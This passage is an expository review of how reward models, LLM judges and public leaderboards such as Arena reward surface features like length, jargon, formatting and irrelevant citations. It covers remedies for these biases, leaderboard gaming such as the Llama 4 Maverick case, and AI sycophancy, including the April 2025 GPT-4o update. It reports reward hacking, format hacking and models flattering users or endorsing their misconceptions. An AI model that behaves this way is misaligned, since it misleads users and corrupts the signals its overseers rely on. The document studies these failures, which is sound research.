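To measure the effect of a feature such as technical vocabulary, Bharadwaj and colleagues have GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite the answer to add the feature, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compare the two rewrites with each other because rewriting also changes the text in other ways, perhaps by making the phrasing smoother. A comparison with the original answer would mix those changes with the effect of the jargon, whereas both rewrites contain them. In one of their examples, exercise maintains healthy blood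 pressure and body weight in the plain version and promotes "adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization" in the version with jargon.

They did not isolate each feature perfectly. One of their lengthened answers about exercise adds useful information, that jogging or cycling should last at least 30 minutes a day. Their example of a vague answer is also a series of labelled headings, so its structure may have helped it.

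Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four open reward models on 100 pairs for each feature and collected three human judgements of each pair. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the features, paid at $15 an hour for tasks of about four minutes each. The vagueness pairs concerned language-processing research, so the researchers judged those themselves. They had the right expertise, but they also knew what the experiment was meant to detect.

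Two measures summarize the results. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the version with the feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority choose differently. (This is a different quantity from the gap between confidence and accuracy in the previous section.)

In an example with ten pairs that differ in jargon, people choose the jargon version in pairs 1 and 2, and the reward model chooses it in pairs 2 to 6. The human skew is 20 per cent and the model's skew is 50 per cent. They disagree on pairs 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so miscalibration is 50 per cent. If the model had instead chosen jargon only in pairs 9 and 10, its skew would match the human skew, but it would still disagree with people on four of the ten pairs.

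### Where the reward models were fooled and people were not

The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5 per cent of pairs and the longer version higher in 60.1 per cent. Across all five features, their ranking differed from the human majority's in 39.4 per cent of pairs.

The reward models matched people's choices more closely on structure than on jargon or vagueness. People chose the structured version about as often as the reward models did, and the two disagreed on only about 13 per cent of those pairs, so if a preference for lists is a weakness, the raters share it. People chose the longer version in only 33.7 per cent of pairs, and the jargon version in 20.9 per cent, against 47.5 per cent for the reward models. On jargon and on vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people in more than half the pairs, about as often as if they had chosen at random.

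At 47.5 per cent, the reward models were roughly indifferent to jargon, whereas people clearly disliked it. Their skew towards vagueness was about 61 per cent, again well above the human rate. Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) had similar faults and differed most from people on length and vagueness.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how much more of a feature one answer had than the other, and correlated this difference with which answer was chosen. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model, meaning that the reward model tended to choose answers with more of these features, while people had a slight tendency to choose answers with less.

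### How a mild tilt in the data grows

All four reward models were trained on the same set of comparisons, so Bharadwaj and colleagues checked 2,500 of them for these features. When only one of the two answers had a list-like structure, raters had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent.

People slightly favoured jargon in the training data but rejected it four times out of five in the experiment. In ordinary data, technical terms probably often come with a more knowledgeable answer, and raters may choose the answer for its knowledge. The experiment's rewriting changed the vocabulary but kept the content, so people no longer had that reason to prefer jargon, while the reward model may have learned to reward the terminology itself. Jargon and vagueness therefore mislead the reward model more than the people it imitates, and Bharadwaj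 and colleagues conclude that training has magnified a slight bias in the data.

Singhal and colleagues had earlier observed this with length. The longer answer won only 56 to 63 per cent of the comparisons in their three datasets, yet among several answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was between 0.55 and 0.72. They tracked how confidently the reward model predicted each comparison during training and found that it learned almost nothing about most of them. The longer answer had won most of the comparisons that the model came to predict confidently, and most of its confident mistakes came from choosing the longer answer when the shorter had won. The model seems to have learned from a small number of easy examples to score longer answers higher, and then done so everywhere.

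If reward models favour length because longer answers win more often in the training data, balancing the data should remove the bias. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every difference in length. On WebGPT the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, so most of its accuracy above chance had come from length. On Stack the correlation disappeared and accuracy fell from 70 to 62 per cent. The assistant trained on the Stack reward model wrote shorter answers than the starting model, and simulated raters still preferred it to the ordinary RLHF version 57 per cent of the time. On RLCD the correlation hardly moved, from 0.67 to 0.62, so the imbalance in wins explains only part of the bias.

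### LLM judges and reasoning models

Recent evidence of bias in LLM judges is mixed for length and stronger for formatting. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the markup for headings, bold type and bullets. On a subset of 30 pairs, four of the judges chose markdown between 73 and 97 per cent of the time, while the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53 per cent of the time and two human annotators 57 per cent. The sample is small, and the result seems to conflict with that of Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose crowdworkers favoured structure as much as the reward models did.

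Soumik tested judges for length bias by padding answers to nearly three times their length without adding substance. The share of pairs in which a judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no length bias (the largest value was 0.010) in 21 judges, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on the chat questions of MT-Bench. The paper warns against generalizing this result, because it used one grading instruction and one way of measuring differences in length.

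A judge that shows little bias in a single comparison may still push an assistant towards longer answers over many training steps. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on maths, programming, translation and chat. They compared several sources of reward, including GPT-5's scores and their own system, in which an AI agent chooses or writes a scoring method for each question. They report that training on GPT-5's scores produced outputs about 30 per cent longer than training that partly used fixed rules. Their averages suggest a larger gap. Models trained on GPT-5's scores produced outputs 33 and 37 per cent longer than those of the two starting models, and more than 40 per cent longer than those of models trained with their own system.

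Some of the extra text may have been useful working. Llama's accuracy rose from 60.5 to 72 per cent on school maths but fell from 49.8 to 43.2 per cent on harder maths. Qwen improved on both. Chat scores rose too, but GPT-5 supplied both the training reward and the final score, so any bias it has toward long answers would affect both.

Feng and colleagues also describe "format hacking". One set of maths problems required four hash signs before the answer, and another required the answer in a box. After training with any of three ordinary reward models, Qwen put its answers in boxes for both sets. Its score on the first set fell from 32 per cent to zero because the checking program could not find the answers. Its score on the second set rose from about 20 per cent to between 36 and 73 per cent, so the model could still do the maths. The reward models had failed to enforce a formatting instruction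 that a simple program can enforce.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, can pad those chains with repeated thoughts and pointless self-corrections that look like careful work. Wang and colleagues call this padding "stalling tokens", though their survey gives no figures for how common it is. *CoLD* (2025) provides evidence that process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning separately, could encourage it. When another language model reworded the steps at greater length while keeping their meaning and logic, the reward models consistently gave the longer steps higher scores.

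Not every grader of reasoning has this bias. *LUCID* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini approved reasoning steps less often than it should have, by 7 to 10 percentage points for steps of up to 200 characters and by about 30 points for longer ones. Length is probably only part of the reason, because long steps tend to come late in a solution and this grader is also harsher on late steps. Training an assistant on its judgements would reward short steps.

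### Charging for length

The simplest remedy for length bias is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each token in the answer. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, training failed to raise the reward on two of their three datasets. On RLCD, answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72, but simulated raters preferred the penalized model to the one trained without the penalty only 44 per cent of the time.

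In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied what else changes when answers get shorter. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a leading open reward model and deducted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer.

| Measure | No penalty | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
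| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes in both. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging. Hedging makes an answer longer, and reward models already give hedged answers lower scores, so an assistant that stops hedging gains reward in two ways. This explains the change in confidence better than the loss of accuracy. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, with four runs at each setting.

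### Taking length out of the score

More refined methods try to separate length from quality within the reward. ODIN, a baseline in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), gives the reward model two outputs, one meant to capture the effect of length and the other used for training. Another method estimates how reward rises with length across many answers, then subtracts that trend from each answer's score.

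Lamparth and colleagues retested a published version of the second method. Across answers to varied prompts, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But some prompts need longer answers than others, so a correction that works across all prompts can fail among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones compared in best-of-N selection. Among those answers, the four newest reward models all favoured shorter ones after the correction, and three had a stronger length bias than before. With one reward model, accuracy on school maths fell by 3.6 points.

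Fein and colleagues instead removed a "length direction" from the reward model's internal activations, as they had done for hedging. When the system chose among 64 answers, the average strength of the correlation within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Win rates adjusted for length, as on some public leaderboards, improved for four of the five reward models. Accuracy on school maths rose slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. The direction found with maths problems did not work well enough on open-ended prompts, so the method needed a new one for those. Lamparth and Fein worked on both papers, so this comparison of methods is not independent.

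Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, but an assistant trained against it will write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues proved that any test on the fixed collection can fail for this reason, even one that uses the true quality of every answer in it. In their construction, the reward model, the correction and the collection stay the same and only the starting model changes. Depending on the starting model, the correction succeeds, succeeds with a side effect, replaces one bias with another, or makes the answers worse.

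They therefore want developers to optimize against the corrected reward and then measure accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers. They surveyed 30 published remedies and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. Many may still have worked, and 12 were reported to improve answers after optimization, but those 12 had not been checked for side effects.

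### Adding the fault to the losing answer

Bharadwaj and colleagues' remedy is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds synthetic comparisons to the training data. For jargon, for example, they take a pair in which neither answer contains any and use GPT-4o to add some to the losing answer. The reward model then trains on a new pair in which the original winner beats the jargon-laden loser. Adding 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature was enough to change the scores.

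Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and the human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The results differ widely between features, as shown here in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
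|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from zero. These two features had biased the reward models' judgments most and people's least, so there was a large error to correct. The reward models already matched people on structure, and the new pairs made them overshoot.

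The length row shows a weakness of the method. After retraining, the reward models chose the longer version much less often, but their choices matched people's only slightly more often. If every changed choice went from longer to shorter, retraining corrected about nine pairs in every 100 and made about six wrong. The invented pairs always put the feature in the losing answer, so they train the models to penalize it in general and include no example of a question that needs a long answer.

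A single reward model retrained to reduce its bias towards length, jargon and vagueness together chose the version with more jargon in just over 23 per cent of pairs, close to the 20.9 per cent for people. It still chose the longer version in 45.2 per cent of pairs, compared with 33.7 per cent for people, and the vague version in 38.5 per cent. GPT-4o wrote both the training and test material from the same rewriting instructions, so the gains may be smaller for jargon that arises in other ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train an assistant on the corrected scores, the stage at which Lamparth and colleagues found the side effects of a length penalty.

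### When more words are better

Training reward models to ignore length would also be a mistake. Soumik included 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88 to 100 per cent of these pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o did so without favouring padding in the other test, so a judge can distinguish a complete answer from a padded one, at least when the difference is this obvious.

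Fein and colleagues therefore aim for a narrower standard than neutrality, which is that length alone should not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to either of two equally correct ones. This standard works for maths problems, where a program can check correctness. It is harder to apply to advice or explanation, where a longer answer may contain a caveat that one reader needs and another finds tedious.

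Penalizing length could also encourage models to agree with users. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after controlling for the model and the prompt, probably because disagreeing tactfully takes more explanation. However, the length penalty in their own training run did not measurably increase agreement.

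## Winning votes on public chatbot leaderboards

Most of the comparisons described so far came from paid raters or language models. Chatbot Arena collects comparisons from anyone who wants to vote. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the website in 2023. It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena.

A user types a question, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the user votes for one answer or for a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the reveal do not count. These voters have one advantage over paid raters because they asked the question and know what they wanted, but they may not know whether the answer is right.

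The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model to give each chatbot one score, instead of scoring each answer. Beating a strong opponent raises a chatbot's score more than beating a weak one. The scores follow the scale of chess ratings, on which a chatbot with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64 per cent of decided votes, and one with a 10-point lead 51 per cent.

The votes matter to developers for two reasons. First, they produce a public score that works as advertising. Arena (2026) reported that the site had more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes by June 2026. Second, the votes are training data. Under its earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena offered developers up to 20 per cent of the votes on the unreleased models they tested there, and researchers, including Wen and colleagues, have trained reward models on published Arena votes. A surface feature that wins votes can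 therefore raise a model's rank and influence how its successors are trained.

### The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. The launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on a blog, gave an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That score was enough for second place, but people could not download the version that earned it.

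LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, reported that the version's answers in these battles were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Surge AI gives an example in which a user asked the time and got bulleted options, bold type and emojis, but no direct answer.

LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to an 11 April user post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, AiNews reported.

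In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clear that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference. LMArena also announced a change to the rules. Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's defence that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the model's name included the word "Experimental". But readers were not told that the score belonged to a different model from the one available to them.

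Two versions of one model ranked 30 places apart, which suggests that tuning for conversation can win many votes. It is hard to tell which change won them, because length, formatting and emoticons changed together, and tone probably did too. The votes also don't show which answer was correct. Voters may just have enjoyed the chattier answers. If so, the people misled were those who took the ranking as a measure of the released model's ability.

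Surge AI claims that Arena users choose impressive-looking answers over correct ones. It checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. The company sells human-labelled data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that free votes are unreliable. The figure is also surprisingly high, since picking winners at random would produce about 50 per cent disagreement on votes that weren't ties. On Arena's search leaderboard, researchers found that experts agreed with users 68 per cent of the time.

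### Taking style out of the score

LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, already had a partial correction for style. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, August 2024) sought to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high while Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience suggested.

Style control adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = strength(A) − strength(B) + γ × style difference

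The full version has four such terms, for answer length, headings, bold text and lists. LMSYS calculates each style difference by dividing the gap between the two answers by their total, then rescales the four differences to make them comparable. Dividing by the total makes a 20-token gap small between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but large between answers of 20 and 40. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients (γ) together from all the votes, and the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths.

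As an example, suppose two models called Florid and Terse meet in 1,000 battles.

| | Battles | Florid wins |
|---|---|---|
| Florid's answer is longer | 800 | 480 (60%) |
| Terse's answer is longer | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| All battles | 1,000 | 540 (54%) |

Without an adjustment for length, Florid leads by 28 points. To adjust for it, the style difference is set to +1 when Florid's answer is longer and −1 when Terse's is. The log-odds of a Florid win are 0.41 in the first row and −0.85 in the second. Florid's strength relative to Terse's is the midpoint of these values, −0.22, and the length coefficient is half the distance between them, 0.63. With answers of equal length, Florid would win only 44.5 per cent of the time and trail by 38 points. Its unadjusted lead came from writing the longer answer in four battles out of five.

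In the real votes, length had a coefficient of 0.249, so a one-unit increase in the rescaled length difference raises the chance of winning an even match from 50 to 56 per cent. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were all about 0.03 or less. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists therefore came from the length of the answers that contained them.

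The correction moved some models a long way. "Hard prompts" are a subset of more demanding questions.

| Model | Overall rank, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

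Style control adjusts for length whether the extra text is padding or substance. If the longer answers in the example had won because they worked the problem through and were more often right, the 1,000 votes would look the same, and the correction would remove part of Florid's real advantage. LMSYS acknowledges this and gives step-by-step reasoning as a case where length and quality rise together. The regression also misses features it does not measure. Arena later extended the method to sentiment, but an authoritative tone or jargon would still count towards a model's strength unless it correlated with a measured feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewriting experiments isolate a single feature better because they keep the content roughly fixed.

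The correction also leaves the votes themselves unchanged, so a developer who trains on them still trains on the voters' original preferences.

### The same correction for an AI judge

AlpacaEval is an automatic leaderboard on which an LLM judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each model's answers to 805 fixed instructions with a baseline model's answers. Its results were easy to influence through the prompt. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's own win rate was 22.9 per cent when it was asked to be concise and 64.3 per cent when it was asked to give as much detail as possible.

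Dubois and colleagues used a regression with terms for the model, the difference in length between the answers and the difficulty of each instruction. They set the length term to zero to estimate the win rate if both answers had been equally long. This narrowed the range of win rates to between 41.9 and 51.6 per cent. An older version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places, while several preference-tuned open models fell by eight. They think this is consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias towards longer answers.

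Across 38 models, the corrected ranking also matched Chatbot Arena's more closely, with a correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94, although the gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The closer match suggests that the AI judge favoured length even more than Arena's voters did. It does not show that the corrected ranking is free of length bias, because Arena had no style control at the time.

The length correction created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and leave intact only those that were much better than the baseline's. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and remove them from the score. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the win rate rose from 3.7 to 25.9 per cent, and limiting the size of the length term reduced it only to 12.2 per cent. Ordinary length instructions also still affect the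 score somewhat. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports corrected win rates between 23 and 29 per cent for one model, depending on its target length.

### Citations that do not support the claim

Citations can make an answer look expert, as tone and vocabulary can, but they are easier to check because a reader can open the cited page and compare it with the claim. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines votes on models that search the web and cite what they find. Its data come from a section of Chatbot Arena between March and May 2025, and include 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes, with 13 models and 11,650 users in 136 countries.

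In a Bradley–Terry regression that included features of the answers, as in style control, longer answers did better (coefficient 0.334), and so did answers with more citations (0.209). The effect of citations was largest for requests for analysis and not significant for requests for guidance, such as help with debugging.

To check the citations, Miroyan and colleagues took about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request and downloaded more than 20,000 of the cited pages. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into claims and judged whether the cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Human experts checked a subset of these judgements.

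| Kind of citation | Association with winning votes |
|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 0.29 |
| Irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 |
| Contradicts the claim | Not significant |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes almost as strongly as supporting ones. If voters had been checking the links, irrelevant citations should have counted for much less. The estimate for contradicting citations was not significant, which could mean that voters were indifferent to them or that there were too few cases to detect an effect.

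This is the most direct evidence from a public leaderboard that looking expert can win votes even when the substance is missing, but it is a correlation. Answers with more citations may also cover more ground, and voters may have rewarded the coverage. The "irrelevant" citations also included some that led to pages on a related topic, or to pages from which the model had drawn an inference that went slightly beyond the text. An experiment that added irrelevant links to otherwise identical answers would show whether the links themselves win votes.

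Voters did not favour every mark of authority. Answers did slightly worse when they cited Wikipedia and slightly better when they cited technical sites, blogs or social media. After reading some of the rejected answers, Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for questions about current events. That preference seems reasonable, and it suggests that these users were judging relevance to some extent.

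### Choosing among private variants

A developer can also win votes by entering many versions of a model and keeping the most popular. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million battles and 243 models. They identified 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March. The site published scores only for models that developers went on to release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

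Picking the highest-scoring of several model variants is best-of-N sampling, with whole models in place of answers and voters in place of the reward model. The chosen variant may really appeal more to voters, or it may have been lucky in its votes.

To measure how much scores vary by chance, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B on Arena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a developer who can publish the higher of two such scores still benefits.

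Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about how much testing several variants raises the best one's score through luck. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation and reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that these numbers depend on how widely the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, enough to turn an even match into a 52 per cent chance of winning. It also argued that this advantage disappears as new votes come in after release. Arena seems to have the stronger argument about the effect of luck.

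If voters really prefer one version of a model to another, new votes will not erase its advantage. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, although their margins of error overlap. Arena considers choosing among versions this way useful because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This holds to the extent that voters prefer better answers. If they also favour length and irrelevant citations, choosing among 27 variants selects for those traits too, and later votes from people with the same tastes will confirm the choice.

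Singh and colleagues also tested what a developer gains by training on Arena data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with Arena conversations making up 0, 30 or 70 per cent of the training examples. An LLM judge compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The win rate rose from 23.5 to 42.7 and then 49.9 per cent. The improvement did not carry over to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where accuracy went from 66.5 to 64.4 and then 65.9 per cent.

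Arena replied that Arena-Hard contains no human votes and cannot represent its leaderboard. The gain may also come from practice on the kinds of questions Arena users ask, which need not involve any surface feature. About 7.3 per cent of the prompts that Cohere received from the site in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

### The leaderboard in 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets a developer test several variants of a model anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before testing is complete. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to set a public limit on the number of variants, such as three at a time. Arena has done neither, and its only stated limit is the capacity of its system.

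Arena has tightened its rules around model releases. Since September 2025, a model that was tested anonymously carries a "preliminary" label until it has collected enough new votes, which deals with the part of its score that came from luck. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard before general release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the same as the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ, as they did with Maverick.

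Arena still uses style control, though not everywhere. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the search leaderboard returned to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default, because style had different effects there and Arena wanted to study them first. In May 2026 Arena added corrections for two more biases, which it noticed after it began turning some ordinary chats into battles. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to.

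None of these corrections checks whether an answer is true. In July 2026 Arena introduced a factuality ranking, which combines votes with the correctness of the claims in each answer. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) says users have to switch it on. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between scores for votes and scores for correctness, and called them "largely orthogonal". This is partly because a model can avoid false claims by refusing to give an informative answer, which voters dislike. Even so, a high rank by votes is weak evidence that a model's claims are true.

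Later that month, Arena also began using reward models based on millions of its users' votes to score chatbots, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). These AutoEval scores provide a rating for a new model before enough people have voted on it. They could also magnify a mild preference among voters. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that this happened when reward models learned from raters who slightly favoured jargon.

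## Agreeing with the user: preference data and the 2025 GPT-4o update

Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, and they often already have an opinion about the subject. An answer can win the vote by endorsing that opinion. This kind of sycophancy is harder to measure than length or formatting because agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it (feedback sycophancy) and shifted their answers towards a guess the user offered (answer sycophancy). They often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, though they could name the right poet if asked (mimicry sycophancy). They gave up right answers when the user replied "I don't think that's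 right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Those assistants are now obsolete, but most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, so they could also examine the preference model behind Claude 2, which outsiders could not.

### What raters rewarded in 2023

Anthropic had published a large set of comparisons, hh-rlhf, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. Sharma and colleagues sampled 15,000 of these pairs and had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression estimated how much each feature raised the chance that an answer was chosen when the other features were equal. It predicted 71.3 per cent of choices in data it had not seen, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same comparisons.

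No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful answers also did better. Raters therefore favoured both truth and agreement, which conflict only when the user is wrong. The regression covers all kinds of prompts, so it does not show which they preferred when the user was wrong. It also controls for truthfulness only as well as GPT-4 could judge it.

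### Optimising against Claude 2's preference model

Claude 2's preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. Sharma and colleagues used it for best-of-N sampling, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model. Answer sycophancy and mimicry sycophancy fell as N rose. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which used the same preference model, feedback sycophancy and mimicry sycophancy rose. Sharma and colleagues did not find out why mimicry fell in one experiment and rose in the other, beyond noting that the details of optimisation matter.

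Even where sycophancy fell, it could have fallen further. When the researchers added a request for truthful answers before each conversation and rescored the answers with the same preference model, the highest-scoring answers were consistently less sycophantic. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. But Sharma and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning would have removed the sycophancy if the preference model had strongly penalized it.

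To test what happens when truth and agreement conflict, they collected 266 misconceptions and wrote three kinds of reply to each. The first only corrected the user, the second also explained why the user was wrong, and the third agreed persuasively. For the persuasive replies, they used the best of 4,096 drafts as rated by another preference model, which made the test demanding.

Claude 2's preference model scored persuasive agreement with a user's misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Some of this probably reflects a preference for detail, since the bare corrections explained nothing. Corrections with explanations are a fairer comparison, and the preference model usually scored them above persuasive agreement. On the hardest misconceptions, though, it scored persuasive agreement higher 45 per cent of the time.

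Crowdworkers without internet access compared the explained corrections with the persuasive replies. They too mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Because the crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, Sharma and colleagues expected them to be better judges than the users who had.

The researchers then prompted a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers for each of the hardest misconceptions and used the preference model to select one. About 75 per cent of the selected answers were sycophantic, compared with about 25 per cent if a perfect judge of truth had made the selection. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the preference model selected a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

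### Why agreement can rise and fall at once

Shapira and colleagues made measurements that help explain such mixed results. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or a challenge to the assistant's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. The reward tilt is the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones.

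Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. This was slightly more common when the user challenged the assistant's answer. On the remaining prompts, they favoured correction.

The same researchers proved a covariance result that implies optimisation should make agreement more common on the first group of prompts, where the tilt is positive, and less common on the second, where it is negative. They tested this with best-of-N sampling and found that agreement rose with N in the first group and fell in the second. They had measured the tilt on answers from a different model, so the test did not simply select from the answers used to define the groups.

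An average over all prompts can hide this pattern. Suppose an assistant begins by endorsing 30 per cent of false beliefs. Optimisation raises this to 45 per cent on the 35 per cent of prompts with a positive tilt and lowers it to 22 per cent on the others. The average stays at 30 per cent, although the assistant has become much worse on about a third of the questions. In the experiment, however, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than the model it started from.

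Shapira and colleagues told their model which side to take in the 128 answers. The 30 to 40 per cent figure therefore describes how the reward models score agreement, not how often an assistant would agree in ordinary use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

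The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Others involved more recent data and memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations. OpenAI had tested each change separately and found it beneficial.

Testing new reward signals separately can miss the problem. Suppose the existing signals favour a correction over a flattering answer by 0.3 points, and two new signals each favour the flattering answer by 0.2. The correction still scores 0.1 higher if either new signal is added alone, but the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher if both are added.

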